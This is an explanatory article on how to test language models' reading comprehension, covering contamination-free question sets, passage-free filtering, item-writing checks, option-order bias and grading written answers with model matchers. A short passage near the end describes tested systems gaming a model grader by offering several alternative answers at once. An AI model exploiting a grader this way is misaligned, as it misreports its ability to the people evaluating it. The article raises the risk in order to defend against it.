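Invented stories prevent a system from looking up or remembering the facts. Very recent texts do the same for a while, and a program can collect them cheaply. Li and colleagues built OKBench from news articles published in the previous 24 hours. GPT-4.1 writes five questions per article, then checks each question for clear dates and names and for any mention of "the article". A set of 2,350 questions cost about $4.21. Human reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 200 questions to be clear, and found no wrong answers in a second sample.

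Even so, models can answer many of the questions without the articles, and the checking step doesn't test for this, though it easily could. A limitation that is harder to fix is that every answer must be a name, place, date, number or similar item copied from the article. This makes answers easy to verify, but it rules out questions like why Mina went home, whose answer the text never states.

Test makers can also filter items by running several systems without the passages and dropping the items those systems answer correctly. With four options, a single system would get a quarter of the good items right by luck, so those items would be lost. If test makers drop an item only when at least three of four systems answer it correctly, blind guessing would remove about 5% of good items. The figure would be somewhat higher in practice because real systems tend to make similar guesses. Testers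 then need different systems to measure how much guessing is still possible, because the filter selects items that the original systems tend to get wrong.

Filtering conflicts with the template of understanding. Many facts in a record are what anyone would expect, such as a dog's dislike of rain, and a filter removes the questions about them. The test then gives more weight to surprising stories, and a system could fail to follow ordinary ones without anyone noticing.

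Writing each story in two versions avoids this. In a second version, the sun is shining, and Rover runs back in when he hears someone fill his bowl. The question and options stay the same, but the correct answer is now D. A system that can't see the story can't tell the versions apart, so if it gives the same answer to both, it gets at most one right. A system without the passages scored at chance on the balanced collection of debate speeches for the same reason. This method requires twice as many stories, and some questions won't have a natural second answer.

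A filter has to use systems that don't see the passage. In the 2022 experiment by Sugawara and colleagues, the model that some of the crowd workers had to defeat did see the passage. A stronger model, DeBERTa, then got these scores on the questions whose answers people agreed about:

| DeBERTa's input | Written freely | Written to defeat a model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete items | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| No passage | 45.0% | 41.9% |
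| Options only | 34.7% | 30.6% |

The harder questions did not depend more on the passage. Without the passage, DeBERTa kept 30% of its margin over chance on the freely written questions and 33% on those written to defeat a model. Workers who had to defeat the model also wrote more "how many" questions and more generic ones, such as "Which of the following is correct?", which made the test narrower.

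The passage-free scores are fairly low in both columns, and careful selection of writers may be one reason. Of the 1,050 people who began qualification, 49 wrote questions. Their instructions were to write questions that nobody could answer by guessing without reading the passage, and included an example of a bad item that asked for a city but had only one city among its options.

### Checking the wording of the options

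A writer can remove the two clues in the original Mina item, the key's length and its "and", by giving the distractors the same form:

> A. She was cold without her hat, and she wanted another one.
>
> B. The soup was gone, and she wanted to make some more.
>
> C. The dog had frightened her, and she wanted to stay inside.
>
> D. Her grandfather was out, and she wanted to come back later.

Every option now has 11 words, and each gives a believable reason to anyone who hasn't read the story.

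Teachers have rules for writing multiple-choice questions, and in *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues took 19 of them from a 2006 study of nursing exams. An item should have a single best answer, plausible distractors, and options that are equal in length and fit the question grammatically. It should avoid vague terms, "all of the above" and "none of the above". The question should also be clear, which is easy to get wrong. A sample question in Dunietz and colleagues' paper asks where Rover was after he ran through the door, but he runs out and then back in, so both "in the yard" and "in the house" are defensible.

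The tool asks a language model about each rule separately. To see how far such judgements can be trusted, Balepur and colleagues compared them with human ones, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The best single model agreed with people about writing errors 82% of the time on items from AI benchmarks, for a kappa of 0.53. On questions written for students, it agreed 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33. Errors were rare in the student questions, so a judge that never reported one would have agreed with people 93% of the time. The published figures imply that roughly seven in ten of the model's warnings about these questions were false alarms. School exams are a common source of reading items, so a person should check each warning before anyone deletes an item.

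The tool checked 12 benchmarks, and in seven of them it found at least two errors in over 90% of the items. Benchmarks taken from student exams had fewer errors than those written by crowd workers or programs. Across the benchmarks, ten models scored an average of 75% on items with at least two errors and 84% on the rest.

Removing badly written items changed the models' ranking by up to two places, whereas removing items found online or items with shortcuts did not change it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, but it was also the judge for seven of the 19 rules. It may have flagged items that it had trouble answering itself, which could account for part of its rise.

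Repairs often create new errors. Balepur and colleagues gave three language models faulty TruthfulQA items with a list of the errors and asked for corrected versions. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new error. The cleaning that turned HellaSwag into GoldenSwag raised the share of items with grammatical mismatches between question and options from 68% to 79%. A repaired test therefore has to go through all the checks again, including the options-only test, because clues can survive cleaning.

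### Making guessing and elimination harder

If one option is always right, a system can succeed by choosing whichever option seems least wrong. Raman and colleagues put the option "No other option is correct" into every question, so a system can't assume that one of the other options is right. The new option replaces the correct answer in only 1/k of the questions, where k is the number of options, and a random distractor in the rest, so always choosing it scores no better than guessing.

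The effect on elimination is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose a system can rule out two particular distractors on every four-option item and picks blindly among the rest. It normally scores 50%. With the new option, its expected score is

1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × (1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/3) = 0.42

The first term covers items in which the new option replaced the correct answer. In the other items, it replaced a distractor. Two candidates remain if that was the one distractor the system could not rule out, and three remain otherwise. A system that can reject every wrong option by checking it against the passage scores no lower, and it shouldn't, because checking options this way requires reading.

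When Raman and colleagues showed models the options without the question, adding the option "No other option is correct" cut the lead of reasoning models over other models from 12.6% to 5.3%. Part of the drop came from reasoning models choosing the new option too often. They chose it 56% of the time, although it was right 25% of the time, and their written reasoning suggests that they took the items for trick questions. They did this much less when they could see the question. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, for example, wrongly chose the new option in only about 6% of the items that still contained the original correct answer.

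The item-writing rules forbid "none of the above" because it can mislead test-takers. The option also makes no sense in a question about the best title for a passage, since one of the listed titles is always the best. It suits questions with a definite answer, such as where Rover was when he barked.

Adding more distractors is another option. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, gave five models lists of Korean sentences and asked which one contained a spelling or spacing error. They used 30 faulty sentences and tested each a thousand times at every list length, with new distractors in a new order. These are the results with the harder distractors:

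| Model | 4 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| A.X 4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% |

The longer list separates the models far better and reverses the order of HyperCLOVA X Think and A.X 4.0. Adding irrelevant text to lengthen the prompts had little effect on the Gemini models and A.X 4.0, so their main difficulty was choosing among so many similar sentences.

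Lee and Son conclude that high scores with few options can overstate competence. The drop in scores from four options to a hundred is weak evidence of that on its own, because each added distractor is another chance for the same small weakness to cause an error. A system that wrongly prefers any given distractor to the key 1% of the time, independently for each distractor, would score 0.99³, or 97%, with four options and 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, with a hundred. All five models did better with a hundred options than this calculation predicts from their scores with four.

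Reading tests can't easily copy this method. Any correct sentence can serve as a distractor in a spelling test, but nobody can write 99 believable wrong reasons for Mina to go home. Answers borrowed from other questions would be too easy for a system to rule out. A tester with a long record of understanding might get around this by listing dozens of true statements about a story, adding one false statement, and asking the system to find it.

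### Option order and reading the answer

Models that are unsure often favour certain positions. With a hundred options, HyperCLOVA X Think chose 71% of its answers from the first twenty, which held only about a fifth of the correct sentences. A.X 4.0 chose 8% from the first twenty and 23% from the last twenty. If a test writer tends to put the correct answer in one part of the list, these preferences raise or lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to reading comprehension.

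Shuffling the options spreads the effect of a model's preference for one position evenly. It is better to present each four-option item four times, with the key in each position once, so that a model that always answers "A" scores exactly 25%. This means running four times as many questions. It also breaks the rule that numerical options should appear in order of size, though testers can follow the rule for those items by using only ascending and descending lists. Shuffling doesn't remove the preference, and a model that defaults to "A" on questions it can't answer still gets a quarter of them right.

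When testers score probabilities instead of written answers, Guo and colleagues recommend that they add up the probabilities of the permitted answers, look at the most probable next token overall, let the model continue writing from that point, and check whether the prompt lacks a final space. In one model, the most common next token was a bare space that the prompt should have supplied.

The permitted answers also have to begin with different tokens. In one test, a prompt asked a model to rate texts from 1 to 5. Adding a space before each number raised the total probability of the five ratings from about 1 in 80,000 to 99%. But all five now began with the same token, the space, so a program that read only the first token gave them identical scores. A high total therefore doesn't guarantee that the readout works. After a change like this, the tester has to run all the checks again and see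 whether the scores predict what they should.

Ordinary scoring by answer letter worked well in the same study. On 240 RACE questions and three Qwen3 models, the most probable letter matched the written answer whenever a program could find a written answer in the reply.

### A specimen report

Suppose a laboratory tests a fictional system, Lector, on stories written for the purpose. A useful report could fit in one table:

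| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stories | 50, all unpublished and written after Lector's training ended |
| Items | 400 with four options each, forming 200 variant pairs |
| Chance level | 25% of items, 6% of pairs |
| Options only | 29% |
| Question and options, no story | 41% |
| Complete items | 84% (95% interval 79% to 89%) |
| Variant pairs, both right | 75% (95% interval 68% to 82%) |
| People, complete items | 95% of items, 91% of pairs |
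| Replies without a clear choice | 3 of 400, counted as wrong |

The first row makes contamination unlikely, but it will stop being true once the stories are public and developers train on them. Anyone who reuses the test therefore needs a new date and a version number. OKBench gives each set of questions a version identifier that records the model that wrote them, its settings and the date.

The second row matters for precision, because the 400 items come from only 50 stories, with eight items each.

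Chance is 25% for single items and about 6% (1/4 × 1/4) for pairs. Lector's options-only score of 29% is 1.8 standard errors above chance, not quite enough to rule out luck. The wording of the options gives Lector little help, although a classifier trained on similar items might find clues that Lector doesn't use.

With the question added, Lector reaches 41% without a story, clearly above chance. General knowledge must account for most of this result. The 16-point margin over chance is 27% of Lector's 59-point margin on complete items. Lector may still have used the story when it had one, so 27% is not the share of its success that comes from guessing.

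Lector gets 84% of the complete items right, 43 points more than without the stories. The interval around this score allows for the eight questions per story. If A is the accuracy, n the number of items, m the number per story and ρ the correlation between results on the same story, the standard error is approximately

SE = √[A(1 − A)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)]

With ρ = 0.1, the standard error is 0.024, and a range of 1.96 standard errors either side of 84% runs from 79% to 89%. Treating all 400 items as independent would give 80% to 88%, which is too narrow. Testers can avoid the formula by drawing whole stories at random many times and recalculating the score each time, much as Guo and colleagues did with RACE passages.

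Lector got both questions right in 150 of the 200 pairs (75%), one right in 36, and neither in 14. So for 36 of its 336 correct answers, or 11%, it got the other wording of the question wrong. Those answers may have come from luck or from a clue in one version, so 75% is the more cautious figure.

People answered 95% of items and 91% of pairs correctly, so the items are mostly sound. These scores correspond to 16 split pairs out of 200, far fewer than Lector had. Unclear questions can therefore explain only a small part of Lector's mistakes.

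The three unclear replies hardly matter, since counting them all as right would raise Lector's score by less than a point. If there had been 40, the laboratory would have had to find out whether Lector had trouble with the stories or with the instruction to choose a letter.

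## Asking for written answers instead

The surest way to stop a system from using the answer options is to remove them. Dunietz and colleagues found free response more compelling than multiple choice, but in 2020 nobody had a cheap and reliable way to grade it.

### Grading in 2020

Grading programs mostly counted shared words. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, checks how many of an answer's words and short phrases also occur in a reference answer. ROUGE, from text summarisation, mainly checks how much of the reference turns up in the answer. F1 combines the two ideas. If P is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, then

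F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer to the question about Mina is "she wanted to make more soup". The wrong answer "she wanted to eat more soup" shares five of its six words with the reference and gets an F1 score of 0.83. The correct answer "to cook another pot" shares only the word "to" and gets 0.20.

Dunietz and colleagues called the correlation between such scores and human judgements "substantial but not stellar", and suspected that the scores would be particularly weak for open-ended questions about stories. Human graders can recognise a paraphrase, but they are expensive, and one may question a system harder than another does or find the same answer more convincing.

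The paper suggested several ways to organise human grading, though it did not try any of them out. One, borrowed from summarisation, uses the merged records of understanding, in which a fact's weight wᵢ is the number of annotators who included it. A grader checks which facts the system's answer covers:

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the answer covers fact i and 0 if it doesn't. If all five annotators wrote that the soup spilled and that Mina wanted to make more, and two added that the soup was for her grandfather, "To make more soup" would score 5/12, or 0.42, although most people would accept it as a full answer. The weights reflect what annotators chose to write down, which is often more than a full answer needs.

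Graders could also ask about one fact at a time and reword the question whenever they suspect a shortcut. They may assume that a system understands the story when it answers "the soup" once, but it also has to explain what happened to the pot and what the carrots are for. The variant groups in the 2020 pilot imitate this with fixed questions. Live questioning is more thorough, but the results are harder to compare if graders ask two systems different questions.

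The last proposal uses no reference answer, because "why" questions have many good answers and the one in the annotators' guidelines may not be the most useful. Judges would instead read two systems' answers side by side and pick the better one, perhaps separately for accuracy, depth and coherence. People generally find this easier than giving a mark, and they notice an omission more readily when the other answer includes the missing point. But the system that wins may still have understood very little. The proposal also depends on people preferring answers that resemble their own understanding of the story, and they might simply prefer better-written ones.

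### How answer matching works

Language models can now do much of this grading. Chandak and colleagues recommend a procedure called answer matching:

1. The system under test gets the question without options. In a reading test, it would also get the passage.
2. It reasons as it likes and puts its final answer between two markers.
3. A second model, the matcher, gets the question, the final answer and a reference answer, which can be the key of an old multiple-choice item.
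4. The matcher outputs 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.

To match, an answer must contain at least as much information as the reference, in any wording. It can be more specific, so "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog", but not the other way around. Numbers can differ by up to 1%. The matcher is prompted to judge only whether the answer matches the reference, not whether it is correct.

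Researchers had often used language models as judges before, but usually without a reference answer, so the judge had to work out the right answer itself. A matcher is given the reference answer and mostly has to recognise paraphrases of it, so it can grade answers to questions that it couldn't answer.

### How well matchers grade

Chandak and colleagues compared several methods by how well their results agreed with the true grade of a written answer. They used Scott's pi, which corrects agreement for chance much as Cohen's kappa does:

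π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

Pₒ is the observed agreement between the method's grades and the true grades. m is the average of the share of answers the method grades as right and the share whose true grade is right. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

They first used the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, took the test:

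| Method | Agreement with the true grade (π) |
|---|---|
| Most probable option, with no options in the prompt | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Written answer, DeepSeek V3 as judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Written answer, Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| Written answer, DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

Qwen3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, judged answers far better with a reference answer than DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, did without one.

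The π of 0.26 for multiple choice is easier to understand as raw agreement. The model got 52% of the problems right in writing, and in 85% of the disagreements between the formats, only its multiple-choice answer was right. Together with the π, these figures imply that the formats agreed on about 66% of the problems and that multiple-choice accuracy was about 76%. With those values, m is 0.64, Pₑ is 0.54, and (0.66 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) gives 0.26. By the same reasoning, the small matcher misgraded only one or two answers in a hundred.

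Judging each option separately gave almost the right total, about 50%. But a π of 0.43 implies that this method disagreed with the true grade on more than a quarter of the problems, so its errors in the two directions happened to cancel out.

The comparison with multiple choice somewhat favors the matcher, because the matcher and the program grade the same written answer. For multiple choice, the model has to attempt the problem again, and a model that solves a problem only some of the time would sometimes get different results on two attempts even if it wrote its answer both times. Comparing the matcher with the judge that had no reference is fairer, since that judge also graded written answers. The 0.26 still shows that a multiple-choice result is a poor guide to whether this model could write the answer to a particular problem.

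A program can't check the answers to most questions, so for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two of the researchers graded about 800 written answers per test, from four models. They compared each answer with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro answer. They based the results on the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both researchers thought suitable for written answers.

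On these questions, the best matchers agreed with one human grader about as well as the other human did, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 came close. Judges without a reference did worse on both tests. More than 80% of the strongest judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers. Multiple-choice scores agreed with the human graders less than the judges did.

The human graders also relied on the reference answers, so this agreement can't show whether a reference is wrong. That matters for old tests such as LVBench, the test on long videos. When Piercy and colleagues had annotators answer its questions again from scratch, the answer marked correct changed on 313 of the 1,530 usable items, about one in five. A matcher using the old references would reject a right answer to any of these items, however well it recognised paraphrases.

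### What matching costs

Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of testing 17 models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Written answers cost no more than multiple choice, even when DeepSeek V3 was used to match them against reference answers. They could cost less with Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model that agreed best with the human graders. Most of the expense comes from the tested models' own output, which was longer when they had options to consider. Matching a short answer against a reference adds little.

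The same should hold for a reading test if the matcher can grade answers without the passage. If it needs the passage, grading costs more for longer texts.

Testers could not have switched to written answers much earlier, because Llama 2 7B Chat, a matcher from July 2023, agreed with the human grades only about as well as multiple choice did, or slightly better. Rankings were also stable across the three newer matchers. Replacing one with another changed a few models' places, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Two of the three are small or medium-sized models that anyone can download, so a tester can keep using the same version after a company withdraws its commercial models.

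### Questions that don't fit

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is correct?" or a RACE question that asks for the best title. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 rate how well each of the 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions would work alone, and only 5,500 passed. They then drew 800 of these, balanced by subject, and kept 493 after their own check. If the rest of the 5,500 passed at the same rate, about 3,400 of the original 12,000 would remain.

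Questions with numerical answers were usually kept, but many questions in law, psychology and history were lost. This is a bad sign for reading tests, whose questions are more like history questions than physics questions.

Questions with several different right answers don't suit the method either, because the matcher compares a response only with the answers on its list. If the listed reason for Mina going home is "to make more soup", then "because a dog had eaten the soup" doesn't match, though it is also a fair reason. Chandak and colleagues suggest writing more specific questions or listing several reference answers. They also exclude translation and summarisation, where nobody could list all the good answers.

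Systems may also learn to exploit the grader, for example by giving several answers at once. The matching prompt allows additional correct answers but also says that the matcher need not assess correctness. A matcher that followed the prompt closely might therefore accept "To make more soup, or because she was afraid of the dog", which contains everything in the reference. Chandak and colleagues did not test such tricks, but they expect developers to optimise for whatever grading method is in use. A tester can reduce this risk by asking for a single answer and instructing the matcher to reject any reply that offers alternatives.

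### Short answers about a passage

The validation used mathematics and academic knowledge, but researchers have since tested model graders on reading too. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) used four tests in which the answer is usually a name, number or short phrase from the passage. People graded eight models' answers to 161 questions, or 1,288 answers in total. Exact match, which requires the same string as the reference answer, had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human grades, and F1 had a correlation of 0.40. Qwen2.5-72B, which graded with the reference answer, had a correlation of 0.85.

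Older measures such as exact match can be much too harsh on current models, which tend to answer in sentences. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7% by exact match and 85% when Qwen2.5-72B graded its answers.

The model grader was best on dates and numbers and worst on occupations, where its correlation with human graders fell to 0.35. For one question, the reference was "actor" and the model wrote "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The human grader marked this wrong and the model grader accepted it. There were only 72 such answers, but graders need a rule about how much is enough whenever an answer can reasonably contain more or less than the reference, which happens all the time with "why" questions.

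A model has little opportunity to favour its own answers when it grades them against a clear reference answer. Ho and colleagues also checked for this bias by counting how often a model accepted its own answer when all six other graders rejected it. This happened in about 6% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and in less than 1% for the other three models.

### "Why" questions and whole books

Answers about stories are harder to grade. *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) cleaned up the literary part of NarrativeQA, a test with written answers about whole books and film scripts. Eight of the 177 books in the test set came with a summary of something else. After the researchers removed unsuitable books, a language model changed 38% of the remaining questions or reference answers.

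Two of the researchers then graded seven models' answers to 500 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting ranking of the models with the rankings from automatic methods. This measure is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite order.

| Grading method | Reference answers only | Book summary as well |
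|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.06 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | – |
| METEOR | 0.44 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.45 | 0.69 |

METEOR also counts shared words, but it accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word. Prometheus 2 is a small model trained for grading. A tau of 0.06 means that two rankings agree on about 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance, and 0.69 means they agree on about 84%. In the full results, the model with the highest ROUGE-L score, NExtLong-8B, had the lowest score from Prometheus 2.

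Seven models make only 21 pairs, so these figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.14 to 0.81 for METEOR and 0.33 to 0.98 for Prometheus 2 with summaries. The results don't establish which of the three model graders is best, or even that they beat METEOR.

All three graders improved when they had the summary. With short answers, Ho and colleagues instead got their best results when the grader did not see the passage. The difference probably lies in the questions. When the answer is a date, the reference contains everything a grader needs, but a good answer to why a character left town may name a cause that the reference omits, and only a grader who knows the story can recognise it. Bonomo and colleagues give the same explanation. Answer matching in its strict form, with one reference and no passage, therefore works well for factual reading questions but less well for "why" questions.

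Testers could combine matching with the weighted facts proposed in 2020. A model would check a written answer against each fact in the record of understanding, so the grade would no longer depend on one official wording. Huang and colleagues graded the written answers about long recordings in much the same way.

The evidence on word counting is mixed. In *CUS-QA* (2025), which asks open questions about local knowledge, BLEU and ROUGE-L scores for whole systems correlated above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness. *BenGER* (2026) found correlations of about 0.7 with human grades on 45 answers to problems in German law. Such answers may depend on particular names or legal terms, which leaves less room for paraphrase than in a story, where almost everything can be reworded.

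Researchers still grade answers about stories by counting the words they share with a reference answer. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) grades NarrativeQA answers with ROUGE-L. Gioffré, Moroni and colleagues (2026) use exact match and METEOR in *INDAQA2*, a test on Italian books. They acknowledge that model graders agree better with people, but object that these graders are costly, may be biased and give results that are hard to reproduce. One of their own examples shows how word matching can give credit to a wrong answer. Asked where a marchesa was going, a model replied that she wasn't going anywhere and was sitting in a drawing room in Bologna. She was in fact going to Bologna, but the reply scored 0.31 out of 1. Another wrong answer, which didn't mention the city, scored 0.13.

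*INDAQA2* also shows that multiple choice can leave out questions about a whole plot or a character's development. The language model that wrote the test could produce decent distractors for questions about a single passage but not for these broader ones, so they are asked only in a form that requires written answers. METEOR may not grade those answers properly. When Llama 3.1 70B saw the first 50,000 words of each book instead of the first 10,000, its multiple-choice accuracy on the main set of single-passage questions rose from 50% to 79%, and its METEOR score on the same questions rose from 23 to 42. On questions that follow a character or place through the book, its METEOR score rose only from 20 to 24. Those questions may simply be much harder, but their reference answers average 24 words, and METEOR may miss improvements in answers of that length because it counts shared words.

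*Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) has a model grade each answer to its open questions about stories five times. The five grades mostly agree, which shows that the grader is consistent but not that it is right. Piercy and colleagues used two graders, which differed by up to 11.9 points, but when the same models repeated the scoring, accuracy typically varied by only a few hundredths of a point. A tester therefore learns more from a second grader, or from a sample that people have graded, than from asking the same model again.

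### Answers from prior knowledge

Even without the options, a system can answer some questions without reading the passage. For example, anyone can guess why Rover the dog ran in from the rain, and the matcher would accept the guess. Language models can also use facts learned in training, as they did when they answered SQuAD questions without the passage.

Famous books are an extreme case, since a model may have trained on the novel, its summary and a lot of criticism. Bonomo and colleagues therefore also ran their models with only the book's title. Gioffré and colleagues mostly chose lesser-known works when they enlarged their collection. Running the test without the passage is as important for written answers as for multiple choice. Writing each story in two versions with different answers also works equally well in both formats.

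### Why its proponents would keep multiple choice

Chandak and colleagues want answer matching to replace multiple choice as the main measure, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside it for now as a safeguard. A clever reply can fool a language model that grades answers, while a program that compares letters is much harder to fool. A system that did very well only when a model graded its answers would deserve suspicion. They also consider multiple choice a reliable measure of how well a system takes multiple-choice tests, though a poor measure of how well it writes answers.

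The check is useful because options usually raise scores, so a system that scores higher in writing than with options is unusual enough to investigate. It may have learned to write answers that the matcher accepts whether or not they are right, but a system can also do better in writing without exploiting the matcher. For example, Minerva-7B, an Italian model that Gioffré and colleagues tested, correctly wrote that certain commissions against heresy came from Turin, but chose Geneva when given four options that included Turin.
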